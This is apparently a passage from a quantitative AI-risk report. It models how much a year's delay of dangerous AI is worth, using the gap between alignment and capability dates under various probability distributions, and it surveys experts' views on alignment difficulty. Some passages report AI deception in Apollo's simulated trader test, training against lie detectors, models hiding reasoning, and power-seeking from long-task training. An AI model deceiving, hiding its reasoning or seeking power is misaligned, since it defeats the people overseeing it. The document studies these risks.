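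Much of the public debate about AI is over when it will arrive. People who are very unsure how long alignment will take can estimate the value of a year without settling most of that debate. They would gain more from knowing how long similar research problems take. A commenter on *Safety timelines* suggested finding past research grants for work that resembles alignment and tracing how long each line of research took. The group replied that it was already looking at how long mathematics problems had stayed open before somebody solved them.

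But the alignment date need not be the more uncertain of the two. If its standard deviation is the illustrative 10 years and the capability forecast is as broad as Ord's, most of the uncertainty comes from the capability date, and a more precise view of alignment would add little. Kokotajlo's interval is at least 23 years wide. A normal curve with an 80% interval of 23 years has a standard deviation of about 9 years, close to the 10 for alignment, so the two dates would contribute about equally to the uncertainty.

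### "We are very uncertain, so delay is worth more"

People often treat uncertainty as a reason to slow down. Written out as a claim about the value of a year, the argument is:

1. Nobody knows when dangerous AI or a solution to alignment will arrive.
2. The two might therefore arrive close together, even if the best guesses are years apart.
3. The less people know, the more likely a close finish becomes.
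4. A year's delay helps only when the finish is close.
5. So the less people know, the more a year's delay is worth.

The first premise has good support. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the Metaculus estimate for the arrival of general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. The second and fourth premises follow from the model.

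The third premise is the weak one, because it holds only while the spread is smaller than the distance between the median gap and zero. That is the case for people who are confident that the race is not close. A confident pessimist who becomes less sure has more reason to want a year's delay, since alignment may not be as late as they thought. The same is true of a confident optimist. For example, someone who expects alignment ten years before dangerous AI, with a spread of 2 years, gains almost nothing from a delay. With a spread of 10 years, they face a 16% chance of catastrophe, and a year's delay lowers that by 2.4 percentage points.

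The third premise is backwards for anyone who expects the two dates at about the same time, because more uncertainty makes the dates less likely to fall close together. It also fails for someone whose estimate of the gap already has a spread of 20 years, unless their median estimate puts the dates more than 20 years apart.

Some well-known appeals to uncertainty survive this objection because they make a different claim, that governments may never act if they wait for a date. *Stop AI Now* compares AI development to a runaway train heading for a cliff in fog. Nobody knows where the cliff is, the train takes time to stop, and the brakes are wearing out as AI companies grow richer and societies come to depend on their products. *If Anyone Builds It* recalls that when the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first one would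 be ready to test in six years.

These arguments are about when to begin a delay. It has to start before the capability date, so uncertainty about that date makes waiting risky. Ord puts about a one-in-five chance on transformative AI arriving within five years, in which case a delay that begins five years from now would come too late. That is a good reason to prepare early, even for someone whose uncertainty makes each year of delay worth less.

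### "We are very uncertain, so a year hardly matters"

The opposite argument starts from the same premise:

1. Either date could fall anywhere within several decades.
2. So no particular year of the gap has much probability.
3. A year's delay rescues only the worlds in one particular year of the gap.
4. So a year's delay removes little risk.
5. So a year hardly matters.

Steps 1 to 4 are sound for a normally distributed gap if the spread is large. The curve peaks at 0.399/σ, so a year's delay is worth at most 2 percentage points if the standard deviation is 20 years, and at most 1 if it is 40. These limits hold whatever the median, so the argument applies to optimists and pessimists alike and is more robust than the first one.

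The argument is much weaker when applied to real forecasts, because a wide interval can still have high density in some years. Ord's interval is 97 years wide, but a one-in-five chance within five years averages 4% a year, and most of the width comes from the long right tail. The second premise therefore requires low density in the years when alignment might arrive.

The step from 4 to 5 is one point, which is large by some standards. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares its estimate of one point a year with "state risk", the existential risk from other sources that adds up as time passes. It estimates state risk at 0.003% a year, about 300 times smaller. According to the same paper, other new technologies could carry as much risk as AI, and that might change the balance, but on its figures a year that removes one point makes a substantial difference.

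A year's delay can also be worth little when the danger is great. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for moving from "nobody can predict how AI will go" to "we should take the plunge". The blog's author, who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, says a person with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true. Likewise, as the spread in the gap model grows without limit, the chance of catastrophe approaches 50%, whether it starts above or below that, while the value of a year approaches zero. Someone who concludes from the low value of a year that things will probably be fine has made the mistake that Astral Codex Ten describes.

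*Stop AI Now* accepts something close to the second argument. It objects that a pause by the United States alone would expire after a few months or years, and that nobody can count on solving alignment in that time when researchers don't know what they need to work out. It therefore calls for an international agreement to stop, which is consistent with a single year's delay having little value.

Both arguments also treat uncertainty about the dates as uncertainty about the gap between them, but the gap can be much less uncertain than the dates. Suppose the median gap is zero and each date has a standard deviation of 20 years. If the dates are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of 28 years, and a year's delay is worth 1.4 points. If the dates have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because the same advances in AI drive both kinds of research, the gap has a standard deviation of only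 9 years, and a year's delay is worth 4.5 points, as long as it holds back only the dangerous capability. A person may have no idea whether dangerous AI is five or fifty years away and still be fairly sure that alignment would come within a few years of it, so their uncertainty about the dates gives them no reason to think that a year's delay hardly matters.

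## When alignment might take decades or centuries

A belief about a date is wide if the bulk of its probability covers a long period, and it has a heavy tail if the probability falls slowly beyond that period. Someone who is certain that alignment will arrive within 100 years, and thinks each year is equally likely, has a very wide belief with no tail. Someone who is 95% sure that alignment will arrive within a few months of January 2035, but thinks it will otherwise take centuries, has a narrow belief with a heavy tail.

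The shape of the distribution affects how much longer a person expects to wait when alignment is already late. The pessimist of the earlier examples had a bell curve for the alignment date, centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 6 years. If 2060 came without a solution, they would have to expect one within about a year and a half on average. With an exponential distribution, an unsolved problem has the same chance of being solved every year, so the expected further wait stays the same however long they have waited. With a heavy tail, the expected further wait grows as time passes. Most people who had watched a research problem run 20 years late would expect a lot more waiting, and only a heavy tail implies that.

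### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the standard treatment in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He defines a problem's difficulty as the amount of resources needed to solve it, and treats any smaller amount as achieving nothing. This matches the assumption that alignment arrives on a single date.

People can estimate the difficulty of some hard problems fairly well. Giving every child a laptop, for example, means doing a known task many times. Cotton-Barratt contrasts this with building an economical fusion reactor, proving the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) or writing down a concrete description of human values. Each of these needs to be solved only once and has no obvious set of similar problems to compare it with. Breaking them into parts does not help much to estimate their difficulty, since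 one part may hold nearly all of it.

Failed attempts are also hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides effort among approaches of unknown quality, where a failure may mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. A decade of failed alignment methods would therefore be weaker evidence that alignment is hard than it seems.

Cotton-Barratt's argument for spreading belief over orders of magnitude goes roughly like this:

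1. A person who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should hold a belief that looks the same whether they measure effort in weeks or in centuries. Only a power law has that property.
2. If z units of work have already failed, the belief becomes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that one more unit succeeds is α/z. The number α sets how thin the tail is.
3. Real people know a little more than nothing, so their belief is a smooth hump on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the difficulty by ten.
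4. A wide, smooth hump is nearly flat over short stretches, so a flat box on that scale is a usable approximation. This is the *log-uniform* distribution.

### Between 1 and 1,000 years of work

Suppose alignment needs between 1 and 1,000 more years of work at a constant pace, with a log-uniform distribution over that range. The chance that it takes less than z years is ln(z)/ln(1,000), and the density at z is

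1 / (z × ln 1,000) = 1 / (6.9z)

If dangerous AI arrives z years from now, the marginal value of delay is this density. The table also includes a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with the same median of 32 years and the same spread on that scale.

| Dangerous AI arrives in | Chance that alignment is in time, log-uniform | Value of delay, log-uniform (points per year) | Value of delay, log-normal (points per year) |
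|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 years | 33% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 30 years | 49% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 years | 67% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Each doubling of the available time adds the same 10 points, because ln 2 is a tenth of ln 1,000. Going from 3 years to 6 helps as much as going from 30 to 60, but takes 3 years of delay instead of 30. A year of delay is therefore worth most to people who have the least time, although they also face the highest risk.

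These values are based on what people know today. If alignment is still unsolved in year 10, they can rule out the first ten years, and a further year is then worth 2.2 points instead of 1.4. Their median estimate for when alignment will be solved also moves from year 32 to year 100.

The log-normal column differs from the log-uniform one by less than half, so the choice of distribution matters little in the middle of the range, but it does matter at the near end. The log-uniform distribution gives no chance of success before year 1 and the highest density right after it, while this log-normal distribution peaks at about seven months from now. Few alignment researchers would defend either belief.

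The log-uniform values depend only moderately on the endpoints. With an upper end of 100 years instead of 1,000, they all rise by half, as long as dangerous AI arrives before year 100. With an upper end of 10,000 years, they fall by a quarter. Cotton-Barratt's rule of thumb for real ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability. The range from 1 to 1,000 years narrowly fails this test because it puts 33% on each factor of ten. To pass, the upper end would have to be at least about 2,150 years.

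### Objections to the log-uniform prior

The prior represents ignorance, so anyone who knows something about a problem's structure should depart from it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on a similar assumption, and a commenter on the post offers the COVID vaccine as a counterexample. Raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of solving the problem, since neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion did.

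Alignment probably has a floor of this kind, because the alignment date is when a method is in use, and developers would need time to test and install even a brilliant idea. If that takes five years on top of the log-uniform research time, a year's delay is worth nothing when dangerous AI arrives in 3 years and 2.9 points when it arrives in 10, twice the figure in the table. So the advice that delay matters most when time is shortest depends on there being no floor. The amplification plan that tsvibt models is an extreme case, with no chance of success for its first 20 years.

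Another objection is that the prior assumes what it is supposed to explain. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses why extra thinking brings less and less progress. One explanation is that lines of inquiry differ in promise by orders of magnitude, which, according to the post, "to a large extent" assumes the conclusion. Similarly, the value of a year falls in the table because the scale is logarithmic, so the fall is not evidence for that scale. When a reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay asked him whether any set of solved problems had followed a Pareto distribution, he named none and said he wasn't really defending the Pareto.

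Cotton-Barratt does offer evidence for a related claim about whole fields, the law of logarithmic returns. It holds that where people work on many different problems, each doubling of resources yields about the same benefit. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially. His companion essay derives the law from three assumptions, one of which is that no single discovery is much more valuable than the next best. Alignment in the gap model is much more valuable than any other discovery, so the evidence about fields supports the prior only indirectly, by making it more believable that difficulties in general are spread over orders of magnitude.

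### Years of effort are not years on the calendar

The table assumes researchers work at a constant pace. Cotton-Barratt points out that if resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress becomes linear in time, and this changes the value of a year's delay a great deal.

Suppose alignment needs between 1 and 1,000 times the total work that people have done so far, again with a log-uniform distribution, and that this total grows by 20% a year. The total then doubles every 3.8 years. Each doubling still adds about 10 percentage points to the chance that alignment is solved, so each year adds about 2.6. A year's delay therefore adds about 2.6 points whether dangerous AI arrives in 3 years or in 30, provided alignment research keeps growing during the delay. Researchers would cover the whole range in 38 years, so the log-uniform distribution over work becomes a uniform distribution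 over the next 38 years.

The field cannot grow by 20% a year forever, and when growth slows, possible alignment dates again have a long tail. But someone who says that alignment "might take 1,000 years" should say whether they mean at the present pace. If they do, and they expect the field to grow, the date they have in mind is much less than 1,000 years away.

### The same middle with different tails

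So far, this report has treated the date when dangerous AI arrives as fixed. If the arrival date of alignment is uncertain too, the gap between the two dates may have a heavy tail in either direction when both can vary. Comparing two probability distributions of the gap that have the same middle but different tails shows how the tails affect the value of a year's delay.

The Cauchy distribution is symmetric with a single peak, like the normal, but its density far from the centre falls only with the square of the distance. At a distance x from the median its density is

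1 / (πs × (1 + x²/s²))

where s is the distance from the median to either quartile. With s = 5 years, half of the probability lies within 5 years of the median, and the middle half (the interquartile range) is 10 years wide. A normal distribution with the same middle half has a standard deviation of 7.4 years.

| Median gap m | Value of delay, normal (points per year) | Value of delay, Cauchy (points per year) | Chance of catastrophe, normal | Chance of catastrophe, Cauchy |
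|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 5.4 | 6.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 2.2 | 1.3 | 91% | 85% |
| 30 years | 0.0015 | 0.17 | 99.997% | 95% |

At m = 30, a year's delay is more than a hundred times as valuable under the heavy-tailed Cauchy belief as under the normal belief. A person with the normal belief is practically certain of disaster with or without the delay. A person with the Cauchy belief sees a 5% chance that alignment arrives in time and a small chance that it arrives just too late, in which case the delay would help. The resulting value of 0.17 percentage points is small compared with the other rows, but it is still more than fifty times the yearly existential risk from other sources estimated in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*

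The Cauchy curve has more probability in its tails than the normal curve, but less at moderate distances from the median. Both curves put half of the probability within 5 years of the median. The normal curve puts 46% between 5 and 15 years from the median and only 4% beyond that, while the Cauchy puts 30% and 20% in those ranges. A year's delay is therefore less valuable under the Cauchy belief when the median gap is between about 2.5 and 15.5 years in either direction. People who expect alignment to arrive ten years after dangerous AI gain less from a delay if their uncertainty has heavy tails, even though they are less sure of catastrophe.

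A year's delay also has a lower maximum value if the gap follows a Cauchy curve instead of a normal one. For a gap with median m, the maximum is 16/|m| points with a Cauchy curve, reached when s equals |m|, and 24/|m| points with a normal curve.

People rarely know which of the two curves describes their belief. Someone who expects alignment to be 30 years late and gives the Cauchy curve only a 10% chance of being right should value a year at about 0.019 points, twelve times the figure from the normal curve. Nearly all of that value comes from the Cauchy curve, even though they think it is probably wrong. Anyone who claims that a delay is worth practically nothing therefore needs a reason to trust the far end of their curve, and a good estimate of its middle doesn't provide one.

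### A huge expected wait says nothing about a year

A year's delay can be valuable even when the expected time to alignment is very long. The expected time is the average over all possible dates, and a heavy tail can make it much longer than the median. In the log-uniform case, the average is 145 years and the median is 32. If dangerous AI would arrive in ten years, delaying it by one year still raises the chance that alignment comes first by 1.4 percentage points, as the table shows.

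The value of a year's delay depends on the probability that alignment arrives during that year, so it can stay the same even when the expected arrival time changes greatly. The log-uniform belief puts 10% of its probability on dates between 500 and 1,000 years from now. Moving that 10% to a date a billion years away raises the expected arrival time from 145 years to about 100 million. The value of a year's delay stays the same for any capability date in the next 500 years, because the probability density over those years has not changed.

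Suppose researchers have worked on alignment for 20 years at a constant pace, and their belief about how long it will take is a Pareto distribution with α = 1. Their median further wait is 20 years, but their expected further wait is infinite. If dangerous AI arrives ten years from now, a year's delay still raises the chance that alignment comes first by 2.2 percentage points. The same delay is worth nothing to someone who is sure that alignment will take between 40 and 60 more years, even though their expected wait is only 50 years.

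The value of a year's delay depends only on the probability density at zero of the gap between the arrival of dangerous AI and the arrival of alignment. If the average gap is infinite, some of the probability is on very long gaps, where an extra year cannot help. Only the size of that share matters, not how long the gaps are.

### When dangerous AI might be the slow one

The arrival date of dangerous AI can have a heavy tail too. Scenarios in which it arrives very late add little to the value of a delay, because they already leave time to solve alignment.

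Suppose alignment is equally likely to take any time between 10 and 30 years, a density of 5% per year, and the arrival of dangerous AI is log-uniform between 1 and 1,000 years from now. There is a 51% chance that dangerous AI takes more than 30 years, by which time alignment is finished. There is a 33% chance that it arrives within 10 years, when alignment is in most cases still at least several years away. Alignment might be just too late only in the remaining 16% of cases, so a year's delay raises the overall chance of finishing alignment in time by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5 points if dangerous AI were sure to arrive between 10 and 30 years from now.

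A heavy tail on the date alignment arrives raises the chance of catastrophe, while a heavy tail on the date dangerous AI arrives lowers it. Either tail can make a year's delay less valuable, because it moves probability away from the dates where the two distributions overlap.

Heavy-tailed distributions often put more probability on early dates too. *New Paper*, a note by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a Pareto distribution for the time until people have a clear idea of how far away AGI is. They concluded that people should put much more emphasis on short-term strategies under a Pareto distribution than under a less skewed one with the same median. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy likewise based its AGI forecast on the failure to develop AGI by the end of 2020, using distributions over the amount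 of research effort needed.

Suppose the alignment date is log-uniform from 1 to 1,000 years from now and the capability date has a median of 30 years from now. A year's delay is worth about 0.6 percentage points if the capability date is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 years, and 1.2 points if it follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1 after 30 years of waiting. Under the Pareto distribution, dangerous AI has a 25% chance of arriving within ten years, and those cases account for three quarters of the delay's value. The 23% of cases in which it takes more than a century account for about 1%.

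Cotton-Barratt applied the same reasoning to research in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). If the chance that a little extra work brings success is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done before the deadline, extra work counts most where the deadline is early. In the median of rough estimates he collected from colleagues, AI within 20 years was 0.22 times as likely as AI 20 to 70 years away, but the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total, and present work suited the early problem 1.5 times as well. Multiplying these figures makes extra work on the early case about three times as valuable. A second model, in which work now attracts more work later, favours the late case by about half. The estimates are eleven years old, but the first model's logic also applies to a delay, so the value of a delay depends mainly on the worlds in which dangerous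 AI comes soon.

### Which tail the evidence supports

There is only one alignment problem and nobody has solved it, so evidence about the chance that it takes decades or centuries has to come from other research problems. Mathematical conjectures are convenient because the dates when they were posed and settled are often known.

In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports an analysis by the research group AI Impacts of a list of conjectures from Wikipedia, updated in 2020. The share still unsolved after a given time closely follows an exponential curve, which has a thin tail, with a half-life of 117 years. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures, 60 of which had been settled. They fitted four kinds of distribution. An exponential with a 1% chance of proof per year fit slightly better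 than those with heavier tails, but the differences were not significant.

More conjectures would help only slowly to determine whether the waiting times have an exponential or a power-law tail, because telling the two apart is surprisingly difficult and needs particularly large samples (Heyde and Kou, 2004, *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*). The number of conjectures has also grown by about 2% a year, so most are young. Hisano and Sornette show that this growth alone makes the observed waiting times for solved conjectures look thin-tailed, whatever the true distribution is.

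The same record has a heavy tail when measured in effort instead of years. If the number of mathematicians grows by 1.8% a year, the rate Hisano and Sornette use for world population, it doubles every 39 years. With a half-life of 117 years, mathematicians then settle about a fifth of the remaining open conjectures in each doubling period. If the total work on a conjecture grows at the same rate, the work needed to settle it follows a Pareto distribution with α of about one third, which has an infinite mean. This conversion is rough, since work on a conjecture starts when someone poses it and may not keep pace with the whole profession. But it suggests that the conjecture data are consistent with Cotton-Barratt, because a distribution can have a thin tail in years and a heavy tail in effort.

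Past waiting times may also be a poor guide to future ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models, with varying levels of autonomy, solved more than half of the problems in First Proof, a recent test of mathematical research ability. If AI can also solve problems in alignment research, alignment is less likely to take decades or centuries, though the same progress may bring dangerous AI sooner.

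The dispute about the far tail has little effect on the value of a year's delay unless dangerous AI is several centuries away. Hisano and Sornette's exponential and log-normal fits, read as beliefs about when alignment will arrive, give similar values if dangerous AI arrives in 10 years (0.9 and 1.0 points), 30 years (0.7 and 0.9) or 100 years (0.4 and 0.3). The fits also differ widely if dangerous AI arrives in 3 years, when the exponential gives 1.0 points and the log-normal 0.4. The conjecture data cannot settle that difference, because Hisano and Sornette left out all waits shorter than 20 years before fitting their curves. They suspected that many conjectures settled quickly had never made it onto the list.

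## Beliefs on which a year makes almost no difference

Each belief in the examples so far had one most likely date, with less probability on either side. But many people suspect that the alignment problem is either nearly solved or far out of reach, and they don't know which. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how people might avoid an AI catastrophe, treats it as plausible that aligning roughly human-level AI is "easy, trivial or nonexistent" and also plausible that it is "fiendishly hard".

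For beliefs like this, it helps to sort the possible worlds into three kinds:

- Alignment is *assured* if it arrives well before dangerous AI on any realistic schedule.
- Alignment is *out of reach* if it never arrives, or arrives so late that a delay of a few years could not close the gap.
- All other worlds are *contested*. Their total probability is the *contested share*, q.

A year's delay changes nothing where alignment is assured or out of reach, because the gap G is never close to zero in those worlds. All of the density at zero comes from the contested worlds. If g is the density of the gap within them, then

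marginal value of delay = q × g(0)

Suppose the contested share, q, is 30%, and the gap in contested worlds follows a normal distribution with a median of zero and a standard deviation of 5 years. Then g(0) is 8.0% per year, and a year's delay is worth 2.4 percentage points. With the same q, the delay is worth 6.0 points if the standard deviation is 2 years and 0.8 points if it is 15 years.

The contested share also limits how much risk a longer delay can remove. In the 5-year case, alignment is late in half of the contested worlds, so delay can remove at most 15 percentage points of risk, and a ten-year delay would remove 14.3 of them. This is why people who think alignment is out of reach ask for halts lasting decades and show little interest in a one-year delay.

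### The same risk with a different value of delay

People who argue about AI often compare their probabilities of catastrophe, but these are a very poor guide to the value of a year's delay. Throughout the table, the gap in contested worlds has a median of zero and a standard deviation of 5 years.

| Assured | Out of reach | Contested | Chance of catastrophe | Value of delay (points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
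| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 50% | 0.8 |
| 35% | 35% | 30% | 50% | 2.4 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 8.0 |
| 5% | 65% | 30% | 80% | 2.4 |
| 65% | 5% | 30% | 20% | 2.4 |

The person in the top row thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hopeless. They face a 50% chance of catastrophe and gain nothing from a year, because the difficulty is already fixed and a delay can't change it. Someone with the same 50% risk but no firm view on difficulty gains 8 percentage points. The last two rows show that people whose estimates of the danger differ by 60 percentage points can still agree exactly on the value of a year.

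The bell-curve formula gives the wrong answer for the coin-flip belief. Suppose alignment comes 20 years before dangerous AI in half of the worlds and 100 years after it in the other half. On average, alignment then comes 40 years after dangerous AI, with a standard deviation of 60 years. A normal curve with those values would make a year's delay worth 0.5 points, but the true value is zero. The cap for symmetric, single-peaked beliefs does not apply here, because this belief has two peaks.

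### Eli Lifland's split

In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland divided his own beliefs in a similar way. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%, and split the good outcomes by what makes them possible:

- In 10% of worlds, alignment turns out not to be very hard, and common-sense safety efforts are enough.
- In 20%, people succeed mainly through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AIs in aligning stronger ones.
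- In another 20%, hard technical work succeeds because coordination also slows AI development, which gives researchers a long time with systems that are useful to study but not yet able to cause a catastrophe.

These are shares of all worlds and add up to his 50% chance of success, so the easy worlds make up a fifth of the good outcomes. Lifland thought that timelines probably matter little in the easy worlds. He guessed that extra time matters most where success depends on technical work. Where it depends on coordination, he wasn't sure that later was better, since the leading developers might by then have no concern for alignment. He leaned slightly towards thinking it was, because more time probably brings more warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that alert people to the danger.

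He also gave a chance of catastrophe for each period in which AGI might arrive: 65% before 2025, 60% between 2025 and 2030, 55% in the 2030s, 50% between 2040 and 2060, and 45% after that. Weighted by his probabilities of AGI arriving in each period, these average 50.45%, which matches his overall figure.

If the alignment and capability dates are independent, each year that dangerous AI is delayed lowers the risk by the probability that alignment arrives during that year. Lifland's estimate of the risk falls by 5 percentage points as the arrival of dangerous AI moves 7.5 years, from the middle of the 2025–2030 period to the middle of the 2030s. That is about 0.7 points per year, and the estimate then falls by about 0.3 points per year for arrivals up to 2050. By this reading, a year's delay was worth roughly half a point to someone who thought slowing down would be essential in a fifth of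 all worlds.

The half point probably understates the value he sees in a deliberate pause, since the slowdown he had in mind would give researchers more time with systems that are useful but not yet dangerous.

### The case that alignment is assured

In *Alignment By Default*, an older post, the chance that ordinary progress in deep learning produces aligned AI without special effort stood at about 10%. Some researchers now think it much more likely than that. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job over this, makes the case in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* His argument goes roughly as follows:

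1. The traditional worry is that training an AI hard on an imperfect measure of what people want will give it goals that people don't share.
2. Developers have applied more and more of this pressure, and their models have become better at following the developers' intentions.
3. When models do deceive people in tests, the scenario usually hints that someone wants them to. The safety organisation Apollo gave a simulated stock trader an illegal tip and put it under pressure to make money. When the instructions strongly discouraged or strongly encouraged the misconduct, its rate went to nearly 0% or nearly 100%.
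4. Simple remedies work surprisingly well. Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a model against a lie detector and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.
5. Developers can therefore use each aligned model to help supervise the next one, which is only a little more capable.

Garriga-Alonso adds that he is "not fully convinced". One objection is that today's models behave well because they are too weak to gain anything by misbehaving. He answers that models too weak to seize power are also too weak to hide plans to do so, and that their written reasoning had never shown a plan to take over the world. That is decent evidence about the models he had seen but weak evidence about a later model that can hide its reasoning, and his fifth step depends on noticing when the chain of supervision breaks.

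In the gap model, his position puts A at about the present, so G is almost certainly negative. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, changed his mind in a similar way. In January 2026 he lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If he is right, all future alignment research can remove at most 8 percentage points of risk, and one extra year of research can remove only part of that.

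### The case that alignment is out of reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argue the opposite in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards an AI for its behaviour and does not control which internal drives produce that behaviour. AI built with anything like current techniques therefore ends up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to score well.
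2. The world that such an AI would like best has no place for thriving humans.
3. An AI much more capable than people will be able to get the world it likes best.
4. So if anyone builds superhuman AI with such techniques, everyone dies.

Yudkowsky thinks developers must get alignment right on the first attempt at a dangerous level of capability, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Lessons from weaker systems may not carry over, so researchers would need a much deeper understanding than they have now, which could take decades.

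Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* gives another reason to expect alignment to be late. In it, a computer security expert called Coral says that a novel system built to withstand attack takes at least two years or 50% longer to build than a careless one, whichever is less, and she calls this a very optimistic lower bound. She adds that any trick that speeds up careful work can also speed up careless work. Applied to AI, her argument implies that G is positive whenever careful and careless developers have the same tools.

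A two-year gap wouldn't make alignment hopeless, because a two-year delay would close it. The hopelessness comes from the argument's other claim, that nobody yet knows what the careful version of the work would look like.

Harlan (2024) reported in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that the institute had become "increasingly pessimistic" that people would solve alignment in time and had made public communication and policy its top priority. That choice fits the model well, because if alignment cannot be solved any time soon, another year of research or delay does little, and only a much longer halt could help.

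The first step of the book's argument is the most open to dispute. Transformer reports that developers now start by training models on vast amounts of human text, and quotes Dario Amodei saying that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from it. If those motivations survive later training, the models' drives are less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. The researchers between the two extremes are also divided over whether they survive.

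### The middle

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out a range of scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate ones, success needs substantial further work, and in the pessimistic ones, alignment is essentially impossible. These correspond closely to the assured, contested and out-of-reach cases. In *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, a small play-money prediction market, traders gave 56% to Anthropic endorsing the intermediate scenario before 2030, 11% to the optimistic one, 4% to the pessimistic one and 29% to no such statement. This is a forecast of what Anthropic will announce, so it is weak evidence about how difficult alignment is.

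In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of how hard alignment might be. The scale runs from trivial, through as hard as the steam engine or the Apollo programme, to as hard as P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. Hubinger thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible, and is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. Today's models seem well aligned to him, but he thinks researchers have met only the easy versions of the problem, in which people can read a model's output and see that something is wrong.

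At the start of 2024 he had given rough odds that each of three routes to misalignment would be catastrophic:

| Route to misalignment | Hubinger's odds in early 2024 | His later view |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up training on human text is enough to create a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Further training brings out a misaligned character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | Already seen, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
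| Training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, rewards seeking power and hiding it | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly tested yet |

Researchers have therefore learned most about the route that worried him least.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he reports that automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving, showed large improvements between Anthropic's models of May and November 2025. But he says this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could understand what the models were doing. He plans to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as his team and that they can trust to do it, then have it work on aligning superhuman systems. He also warns that automated research may speed up capabilities so much that little time remains.

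According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*, Amodei's January 2026 essay rejected both "doomerism" and dismissiveness. Transformer reports that he has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. It also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Greenblatt has written that political will and heavy investment could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%.

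Of these claims, Greenblatt's most directly implies a large contested share. If effort can reduce the risk to 7%, alignment is out of reach in at most about 7% of worlds, and the rest of the present risk depends on what people do. But the effort he describes includes money and international coordination as well as time, so we can't tell from his claim how much a year alone would reduce the risk.

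### The logistic success curve

In the dialogue that introduces Coral, Yudkowsky also explains why small improvements don't rescue a hopeless project. Coral's friend Amber has invested in a drone company whose leader ignores security. Amber argues that raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral replies that nobody can simply add ten points, because work on a project multiplies its odds, and this project starts at a million to one against. Good advice might improve its odds fivefold, to 200,000 to one against, which is still a 0.0% chance after rounding. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to 47%.

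A few lines turn this into the value of a year. Let p be the chance that alignment arrives in time, x the years of margin by which people expect it to be early (negative if they expect it to be late), and s a time scale in years. The logistic curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/s))

The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and solving for their logarithm gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = x/s

Each year of delay adds one year to x, so it adds 1/s to the log odds wherever one starts. The gain in probability is the slope of the curve:

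marginal value of delay = p(1 − p)/s

The gap model gives exactly this result if G follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal curve with somewhat heavier tails. With s = 5 years, the standard deviation of the gap is about 9 years, and the values are:

| Chance that alignment is in time | Value of delay (points per year) |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.00002 |
| 1% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
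| 50% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.2 |

A year's delay multiplies the odds by 1.22 in every row, so Coral's fivefold improvement would take eight years. The benefit in percentage points is 250,000 times larger at a starting probability of 50% than at one in a million.

The probability of catastrophe fixes the value of delay in the table only because the table is based on one logistic curve with a known s. Someone who thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hopeless also has p = 50%, but their belief is a mixture of the top and bottom rows.

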